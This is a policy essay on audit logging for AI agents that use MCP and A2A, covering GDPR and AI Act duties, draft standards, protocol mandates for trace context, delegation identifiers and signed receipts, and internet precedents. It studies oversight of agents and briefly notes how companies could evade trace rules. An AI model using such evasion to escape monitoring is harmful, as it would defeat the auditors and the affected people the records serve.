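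People also have a right to a copy of their data. If a rejected applicant asks for a copy, the employer may have to search the agent's prompts, tool results and traces as well as the personnel database, while protecting other people's data and trade secrets. In its 2023 *Pankki S* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that this right also let a bank customer learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but not normally which employees had done so. The case concerned people rather than agents, but a similar request about an agent seems quite possible, and an employer would find it hard to answer if it didn't know when or why its agent had opened the applicant's file.

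The AI Act doesn't override these rules. Article 26 makes the six-month minimum subject to data protection law, and the European Union states in the Omnibus that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from some specific provisions on bias and testing. A company can usually comply with both laws, because the AI Act requires records of events that show how the system functioned, and the company can often record those without copying a whole CV.

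An employer could divide its screening agent's records as follows. The retention periods are examples, since the right ones depend on the job and on how long an applicant has to bring a claim.

| Record | What it holds | How long | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Time, tool, model version, outcome, and a code in place of the applicant's name | At least six months | Engineers and auditors |
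| Contents of decisions | The text and results behind each acceptance or rejection | Until the time for a claim has passed | A few investigators |
| Key to the codes | Which code belongs to which applicant | As long as the records it unlocks | Staff who handle complaints and access requests |
| Debugging text | Full prompts from a sample of jobs, with obvious identifiers removed | A few weeks | Engineers |

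Even with the codes, the event log contains personal data while the employer holds the key, so the GDPR still applies. If a dispute begins, the employer can suspend deletion for that case alone.

A hash chain exposes every deletion, which seems to conflict with a duty to delete. The employer can avoid most of the conflict by keeping the applicant's text outside the chain and storing in the chain only a hash of the text combined with a secret random value. When the text is due for deletion, the employer deletes both it and the random value, and the chain still passes its checks. An auditor can then tell that a record existed but not what it contained. The remaining hash may still be personal data, depending on what else the company holds, so names and email addresses shouldn't be in the chain.

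The GDPR requires a formal impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Where that requirement applies, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's instructions in the assessment. The assessment is a sensible time to decide what the agent will log, because content recorded without a good reason is a liability to the company as soon as it is recorded.

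### ISO/IEC and European standards

Article 12 gives the purpose of logging but doesn't list the fields to record, and standards bodies are meant to supply that detail. In 2025, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging. It describes logging capabilities and an information model, meaning the kinds of facts a log entry should hold and how they relate. It is therefore more specific than Article 12 about what logs should contain, but it covers AI systems in general and doesn't define a format for MCP or A2A messages.

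European bodies have also been working on a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, to support the AI Act. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The standard remains voluntary, and providers can try to prove compliance another way, but most will probably prefer the presumption. The standard's final wording on delegation between agents could therefore matter more in practice than Article 12 itself.

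The European Union's Omnibus mentions agentic AI by name only in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, and the code adds no logging requirement. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which would be a natural place to explain what "under their control" means when several companies' agents work together.

### NIST and guidance that names the protocols

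The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed agents more directly. In February 2026, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper lists MCP among the standards that a demonstration project might use. Its questions include how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to connect those actions to a human's authorisation.

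These are the right questions for the pump order, but a concept paper is a request for comments and sets no requirements. Any guide that follows would be voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another rule required it. NIST's interest in identity overlaps with the IETF's delegation drafts, which are further along in specifying what a token should contain.

The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) names MCP and A2A as examples of how agents communicate, and advises organisations to monitor and log what their agents do. The advice is voluntary and covers how companies run their agents, not which fields or messages the protocols should include.

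| Text | Status | What it specifies about records |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding law that doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems | Purposes and minimum retention, with contents only for biometric identification |
| GDPR | Binding law in force | Limits on contents and retention, and rights of access |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft in 2025, voluntary | Capabilities and kinds of contents |
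| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, voluntary | Logging requirements to support the AI Act |
| NIST's concept paper | Exploratory, not binding | Open questions about logging and identity |
| Singapore's framework | Advisory | Good practice for organisations |

None of these texts requires a protocol to expose anything. The AI Act's duties fall on providers, deployers and, through contracts, some of their suppliers. Artificialintelligenceact.eu defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. MCP's specification is a document, not such a system, and publishing it doesn't make its maintainers the provider of every agent that uses it. A company could meet Article 12 by recording everything in its host, without its MCP messages carrying a trace identifier or the name of the person who gave the instruction.

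## Should protocols make these records mandatory?

Existing law puts duties on companies but lets the MCP and A2A maintainers decide whether messages must carry a trace identifier, a delegation record or a receipt. Making these records mandatory could mean a rule in the specification, a software test, a condition of doing business, or a new law.

### Four ways to make a record mandatory

| Kind of mandate | Who applies it | What follows a breach |
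|---|---|---|
| A MUST in the specification | The protocol's maintainers | The software no longer conforms, and other software may reject its messages |
| A conformance test | Whoever runs the test suite | The software gets a lower score |
| A condition set by a host or registry | The company that runs the host or registry | The server or agent loses access to users |
| A law | A regulator or court | The company may face a fine or have to change its product |

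MCP's next revision could require every tool call to carry a `traceparent`, the header value that links spans into one trace. A call without one would break the rule but still go through unless the server refused it, and a vendor has little reason to turn away a paying customer over a missing `traceparent`. The maintainers could require servers to refuse such calls, as they already do for requests without a protocol version.

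A conformance test is a program that exchanges messages with an implementation and reports which rules it breaks. It mainly influences the developers of kits, who want a good score. Passing is weaker evidence about the finished product, because a company can build on a kit that passes and then switch tracing off.

A host such as ChatGPT could reject servers that return no signed receipt, and a registry, a directory for finding servers, could decline to list them. Both could do this without the agreement of the protocol's maintainers. But a few large companies would then choose the rules, and they might prefer records that are sent to them.

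Only a law or a contract can deal properly with duties that can't be checked from messages, such as keeping records for a year or showing them to a regulator. A law also binds companies that have never read the specification. But it applies only within its jurisdiction, and the pump order might cross two borders.

### What MCP's rules allow

An extension can't make a record mandatory for everyone. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, every extension is off until a developer opts in, and the maintainers of each development kit choose which ones to support. Alexander (2025) proposed this framework in *Extensions* so that developers could try new capabilities "without forcing adoption across all implementations". An audit extension would remain voluntary even at the Stable stage, the most settled stage outside the core specification.

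An extension could still make these records mandatory between two particular parties. When only one side supports an extension, Model Context Protocol lets that side fall back to ordinary behaviour or, if the extension is mandatory, reject the request. A vendor's server could therefore reject requests from clients that send no delegation identifier. A host could presumably decline to call a server that lacks a receipt extension, much as an A2A client can read an Agent Card and choose a different agent.

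A rule that applies to everyone has to be in the core protocol. An extension starts as Experimental, normally passes through Beta, and can then move into the core through a Standards Track proposal, the type that adds or changes protocol features. It then applies to every request that declares the new revision or a later one. Requests that declare an older revision are exempt, so the mandate would spread only as fast as servers stopped accepting old revisions.

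Standards Track proposals also face a testing rule. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal that changes observable behaviour can't become final until the official test suite has a scenario for it. A file must match every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal to a check or to a documented reason for having none. "Observable" covers messages, connection behaviour and the output of local programs. Four invented rules show what this means for an overseer:

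| Invented rule | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Clients MUST send `traceparent` with every tool call | The test fails a client that omits it |
| Servers SHOULD return a signed receipt | The test warns about a server that returns none |
| Servers MAY list the other tools they called | No test |
| Operators MUST keep their records for a year | A documented exclusion, because no message shows whether they do |

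Model Context Protocol exempts a proposal from its testing rule if none of the proposal's requirements is observable. The maintainers could therefore adopt a strict-sounding requirement to keep logs without any test of whether implementations comply. A client that sends no trace context also complies with the current text, because sending it is optional.

An official development kit must pass all the applicable tests to reach Tier 1, the top grade, and 80 per cent of them to reach Tier 2. A Tier 2 kit could therefore fail every tracing test and keep its grade if it did well enough on the rest. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* excludes experimental features from the score, along with tests whose correctness someone has formally disputed. Companies can run the tests on their own servers, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

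A proposal for mandatory tracing would also start at a disadvantage. Under the Model Context Protocol's roadmap of November 2026, proposals in priority areas can expect faster review, while others can expect a longer queue and a higher bar. The priorities include agent identity and delegation, with token exchange among the planned work, but not tracing or audit. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, and the maintainers stop reviewing proposals for it two and a half months earlier, so a campaign that began now would more realistically aim for September 2027.

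### Chan and colleagues' proposals

Chan, Ezell and colleagues argued for records of this kind in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), before either protocol existed. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom certain AI agents are used. One of their examples is an agent that screens CVs, interviews applicants, chooses among them and assesses the people it hired. Bias in such a system might become apparent only when someone compares hiring across many companies over a long time, which no single employer can do.

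The paper assesses three measures. Agent identifiers show whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs record it for later. The paper compares these measures to the ways shareholders check on managers and citizens check on officials. It also notes that the deployer can generally see everything an agent outputs, which makes the deployer the natural party to keep a full log.

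Chan and colleagues wanted more work, before any mandate, on the measures and on how they might harm privacy and upset the balance of power between overseers and those they monitor.

A year later, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, turned from individual agents to the shared systems around them. They propose ways to link an agent's actions to a person or company, certify claims about an agent and give each running copy an identifier. Here too they ask for the ability to make the link, "but not necessarily the requirement". They compare this to a licence plate, which can be traced to a driver through a registry but doesn't display the driver's name.

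Chan and colleagues' remarks on priorities are more relevant to a mandate. A tool that lets a manager stop or undo an agent's action helps a company even if no one else has installed it, whereas an agent identifier helps only if other parties recognise it. A mandate is therefore much easier to justify for identifiers and linked records than for tools that people have reason to adopt on their own. Chan and colleagues suggest that the other party to a transaction could also apply pressure. Agents could be warned away from counterparts that lack certain safeguards, as browsers warn users about websites without encryption.

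*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support visibility standards, including identifiers that show people when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) said that visibility remained limited and argued that both developers and regulators should make it a priority.

By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had found the most agreement on attribution through agent-specific credentials, and less mature work on detecting and remedying harm. The main protocols still require little record-keeping. *AgentRFC* (2026), a security study of five agent protocols, lists the lack of mandatory audit trails among MCP's gaps and finds that A2A specifies no audit obligations. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent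 Coordination* (2026) finds that neither protocol has an identifier for a whole collaboration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal analysis, finds that MCP defines no end-to-end audit across several agents.

### The case for a mandate

A trace is complete only if every company in the job takes part in tracing. If each company does so with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* take part is *p*ⁿ. For the three companies in the pump order, one trace in eight would be complete at 50 per cent uptake, and only 73 in 100 even at 90 per cent. With six companies and 90 per cent uptake, just over half the traces would be complete.

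This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because companies don't decide independently whether to adopt tracing. Large buyers may choose suppliers that trace, and a change to one popular development kit can add tracing to thousands of servers at once. Partial traces also have some value. But the calculation shows why voluntary adoption can look respectable in a survey and still leave an auditor without complete traces. It also explains why companies don't hurry to adopt tracing first, since they gain little beyond what their own logs provide until their partners adopt it too.

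A mandate to send an identifier would solve only part of the problem, because it wouldn't require anyone to record or share a span. A single company hardly needs a mandate, since an engineering manager can order every team to trace.

Mandates are also easier to introduce early. According to Model Context Protocol's *Design Principles*, adding to a widely adopted protocol is easy and removing from it is "nearly impossible". Once thousands of clients have shipped without a field, making it compulsory breaks them. The maintainers wrote in their post on the July 2026 revision that they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm, so a later mandate is harder to obtain than one in that revision would have been.

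MCP has been less rigid than the principle suggests. Delimarsky (2026) recalls in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* that the maintainers added JSON-RPC batching, a way to send several requests together, in March 2025 and removed it that June. The policy now sets a minimum of twelve months between deprecation and removal, with a shorter period for active security risks. Early choices probably do last, including poorly designed mandates. The *Design Principles* page takes the cautious view that a rejected feature can be added later, whereas an accepted one is permanent. For an overseer, though, waiting has a lasting drawback, because nobody can go back and record the orders placed in the meantime.

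Another argument for a mandate is that some parties lack the bargaining power to demand records. A car maker that buys a million pumps a year can insist on traces, but a small manufacturer probably can't. A rejected job applicant has no contract through which to demand them, and a regulator gets involved after the parties have decided what to record.

The process for changing MCP reflects this imbalance. A proposal needs a prototype and the sponsorship of a working group, and the maintainers then weigh how much it would benefit the MCP ecosystem and how much support it has in the community. Outsiders may join the groups, but the companies that build agents can pay engineers to attend every meeting. A legislature can represent applicants better than a working group can. Even so, a regulator with strong legal powers would have a much easier job if the messages already carried common identifiers.

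### How many agents already keep such records?

If most agents already recorded and linked their actions, a mandate would add work for little gain. But nobody appears to have published reliable figures for the share of deployed agents that keep an audit log, the share of MCP requests that carry trace context, or the share of servers that record a span when they receive that context.

The available evidence shows that developers can use tracing, but not how many companies have switched it on. The Python and Ruby kits both support tracing, though neither records anything without further setup. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* names three projects that send trace context through MCP, including the official C# kit.

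The defaults suggest patchy uptake. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, a monitoring vendor's guide, says that client and server produce separate traces unless a developer passes trace context between them. It presents separate traces as useful where different teams manage the two sides, but that is where an outside auditor would most want them joined.

According to Model Context Protocol's roadmap, most implementers haven't adopted its optional content annotations, which let a server state whether a piece of content is for the user or the model and how important it is. Implementers may not know what the annotations are for, and the maintainers are considering deprecating them. Tracing may do better because its use is more obvious to engineers, but the example suggests that publishing an optional field isn't enough to get people to fill it in.

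A useful study wouldn't be very hard to design. Researchers could send a known `traceparent` to a sample of the more than 10,000 published servers, then ask the operators to find it in their records. This would show which servers accept the value and which keep it. Gateway operators could also publish the share of calls that arrive with trace context, without revealing what the calls contain. Until someone does this, any claim about whether voluntary adoption is working is a guess.

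### The case against

Records that let an auditor trace an agent's actions can also let an employer monitor the person it acts for. If every tool call carried the manager's delegation identifier, the company could see when she works and how often she changes her mind. A government could demand the same records. Chan and colleagues respond that an identity can be linked to an agent without being published, since a trusted intermediary could hold the link and release it only to authorised parties. This protects the manager from the freight company, but not from her employer, who runs the system that issues the identifiers.

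*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers an alternative to permanent identifiers. An investigator plants a canary, a distinctive word or idea, in material that a misbehaving agent will read, and the company that provides the agent searches its own systems for it. The method depends on that company's cooperation, but nobody has to register every agent in advance or continuously expose its owner. In the paper's tests, simple word-based canaries achieved near-perfect detection when nobody was trying to evade them, and canaries based on meaning still worked under attack. The method would suit a case where a stranger's agent keeps probing a website. It is less suited to the pump order, where the companies involved are known and the dispute is over what they agreed.

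Trade secrets are a good reason to limit a mandate, but not to reject every kind. Opaque execution is meant to protect the supplier's cost figures and pricing method, and a random trace identifier contains neither. Requiring the supplier to return a list of its tool calls would be much more intrusive, and requiring it to disclose its prompts would be even more so.

A mandate would burden small developers most. The Agentic AI Foundation values optional extensions because they let a server that only offers tools remain simple, and Van Gent made a similar case for a minimal protocol when he proposed deprecating Logging. A volunteer who maintains a free weather tool shouldn't have to run an archive. But the burden depends on what the rule requires. Copying an identifier takes a few lines of code, which a kit can supply once for everyone. Managing signing keys is harder, and storing other people's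 messages securely for a year is beyond most volunteers. A mandate could exempt tools that neither spend money nor change data, although someone would have to decide which tools qualify.

Records may also go unread. A company can satisfy a logging rule by storing data that nobody reviews but a thief could steal. This is a serious objection to collecting contents on a large scale, but a weaker one to keeping receipts, which are easy to store and needed only in a dispute. Before adding a field, maintainers should be able to name who would read it and what decision it would help with.

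Finally, developers could abandon MCP if it demanded too much. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, regard fragmentation into incompatible frameworks and proprietary protocols as the most consequential systemic risk in the field. A vendor could offer its stock tool through an ordinary web interface instead, and the overseer would lose the common headers as well. The vendor could avoid the requirements more easily by continuing to declare an old revision of MCP.

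How likely companies are to leave a protocol that requires these records depends on what they must give up to stay. IBM wound down its own agent protocol to join A2A, which suggests that access to a large network is valuable. Protocols can also adopt the same light rule together. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, reserves the same three tracing keys as MCP, so a developer who switched between the two would gain no secrecy. Requiring companies to disclose contents would be much more likely to drive them away.

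### Three precedents from the internet

Certificate Transparency is the most encouraging precedent for a mandate. Browsers verify a website's identity using a certificate issued by a certificate authority. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and attackers used one to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers responded with public logs, which RFC 6962 described in 2013. An authority submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed promise to include it. The log uses hashes to make tampering detectable, and domain owners can search it for certificates they never requested.

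Chrome began requiring proof of logging for all new publicly trusted certificates in 2018, and Apple followed later that year. If a certificate authority had refused to comply, visitors to its customers' websites would have seen warnings. RFC 6962, the logging specification, was only experimental, so the obligation came much more from a few browser makers' control of access to users than from the specification's wording.

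The comparison with agents fails in several places. Certificates are meant to be public, and the logs have still revealed server names that companies would rather have kept quiet. Purchase negotiations aren't meant to be public at all. Domain owners have a strong reason to read the logs, but it is unclear who would read a public log of pump orders. A handful of browsers could also make certificate authorities use the logs, because nearly all web users relied on those browsers. Large hosts have some of that power over MCP servers, but no program stands between the supplier's agent and the freight company's. The practice of publishing a hash and keeping the contents private could carry over.

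The IETF took the opposite course on wiretapping. In 1999 it debated whether internet protocols should support interception, as some governments required of telephone networks. In RFC 2804, published in May 2000, it said it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. It argued that national laws differed too much for an international body to design around them, and that the added complexity would make protocols less secure. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was right, and it encouraged companies that built such features to publish how they worked, as Cisco did in 2004.

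Later events supported the security argument. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's equipment to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. A standard way to read the contents of every agent's messages would be an equally attractive target.

RFC 2804 defines wiretapping as delivery to a third party without the knowledge of the sender or the recipient. That definition does not cover a trace identifier or receipt that both companies can see in the message, or a log that the deployer keeps of its own agent. The RFC is therefore a strong precedent against secret access to message contents, but a very weak one against open records. Its point about national laws does apply to any rule that specifies which authorities may request what information.

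The dispute over TLS 1.3, a version of the encryption that protects web traffic, resembles a deployer's situation more closely. Under older versions, a bank could give a monitoring device a copy of its server's long-term key to read recorded traffic and find faults or fraud. TLS 1.3 removed that method because anyone who stole the key could read old traffic too. Representatives of the financial industry objected in 2016, when the design was nearly finished. Engineers then proposed ways to restore monitoring inside data centres, including an extension that would work only if the client agreed. The working group reached no consensus on the extension in March 2018, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 without it that August. ETSI, a European standards body, issued its own variant for enterprises the same year.

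The banks had relied on a side effect that no one had promised to preserve. Until July 2026, so did gateways that grouped MCP calls by session identifier. Overseers who depend on a feature would do well to say so while the design can still change. ETSI's variant also shows that a standards body's refusal to support a feature doesn't end demand for it, and may lead its supporters to a less strict body.

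But TLS is designed to keep intermediaries out, whereas an MCP gateway often sits where the deployer has already decrypted the traffic. The banks also controlled the servers at the end of the connection, so they could record there instead, at some expense. The buyer in the pump order can't do that, because the missing records are on the supplier's machines. The buyer therefore has a better case for a transparency hook than the banks had, provided that the hook doesn't weaken encryption.

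### Four rules for the pump order

| Rule | What an auditor could learn | What others would learn | Main cost | Can software detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory trace context | Which requests belong to the same job, if each company records them | Very little | Small changes to software | A missing value, but not a broken trace |
| Mandatory delegation identifiers | Which instruction each action relied on | Which orders share an instruction | Checking who gave each instruction | A missing value, but not a false one |
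| Signed receipts | What one company sent and the other received | Nothing until someone produces the receipt | Managing keys and keeping the messages | Yes, at once |
| Content disclosure on defined conditions | The terms, and possibly the reasons behind them | Potentially prices, strategy and personal data | Secure storage and a process for requests | No |

Of these requirements, mandatory trace context is the easiest to meet, because the value is only 55 characters long and SDK developers would do most of the work. But even if all three companies recorded it, an overseer could not tell from it whether the order was for 40 pumps or 400.

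A supplier could easily evade the rule and still pass every test by putting a fresh random identifier in each outgoing request. A better rule would let a company replace the identifier at its boundary but require it to record the old and new values together, although outsiders couldn't check that it had.

Sharing a trace can also leak a little information. If the purchasing agent asks two suppliers for quotes within one trace and both contact the same freight company, the freight company can tell that they are competing for the same order. The buyer can prevent this by starting a separate trace for each supplier and keeping the link between the traces in its own records.

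A delegation identifier would show which instruction covered a particular purchase. It could be a meaningless code that only the buyer can match to a person, so the supplier would learn at most that two orders came from the same instruction.

The main difficulty is checking who gave each instruction, especially for local tools that run without any login. A mandate would also have to allow for scheduled jobs that nobody requested that day. Developers in a hurry could then comply by labeling everything "unknown". It seems sensible to wait for MCP's planned work on identity and delegation before making the field mandatory, since requiring it without a reliable way to fill it would mostly produce false confidence.

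Signed receipts would do the most to settle the dispute over quantity, because the supplier's receipt would match only the buyer's message for 40 pumps. Neither company would reveal anything new to the other, and the freight company would see nothing. The purchasing agent would notice a missing receipt immediately and could stop before the supplier shipped anything.

Receipts bind both sides, so a buyer whose agent did write 400 would find the mistake much harder to deny. Each receipt also covers only one exchange, so an auditor would have to ask the supplier for the freight booking receipt.

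Requiring a receipt for every stock check would be wasteful, and volunteers would struggle to manage the keys. An extension that hosts and buyers insist on for orders, payments and deletions would provide most of the benefit. It could also lead to the two independent implementations and the conformance test that MCP requires before an extension becomes Stable. If these worked well, the maintainers would have much better grounds for moving receipts into the core protocol.

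Content disclosure reveals the most, and its value depends on the conditions attached to it. A narrow rule might let either party demand the other's copy of the messages between them when a delivery differs from an order. That exposes no secrets, but it adds little for a buyer that kept its own copies. A wider rule could disclose the supplier's messages with the freight company, which would show whether the supplier booked four pallets or forty. A rule that covered internal prompts would also expose the lowest price the supplier would accept.

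Broadening the record requirement helps investigators but gives companies more reason to avoid the protocol. Software can't detect a breach, so the conditions should be set by contract in ordinary trade and by law in fields such as hiring, where the person harmed hasn't signed a contract. Protocol writers could still help by defining a standard format for record requests and exports, so that an auditor with a right to the messages wouldn't have to learn each company's system to read them.
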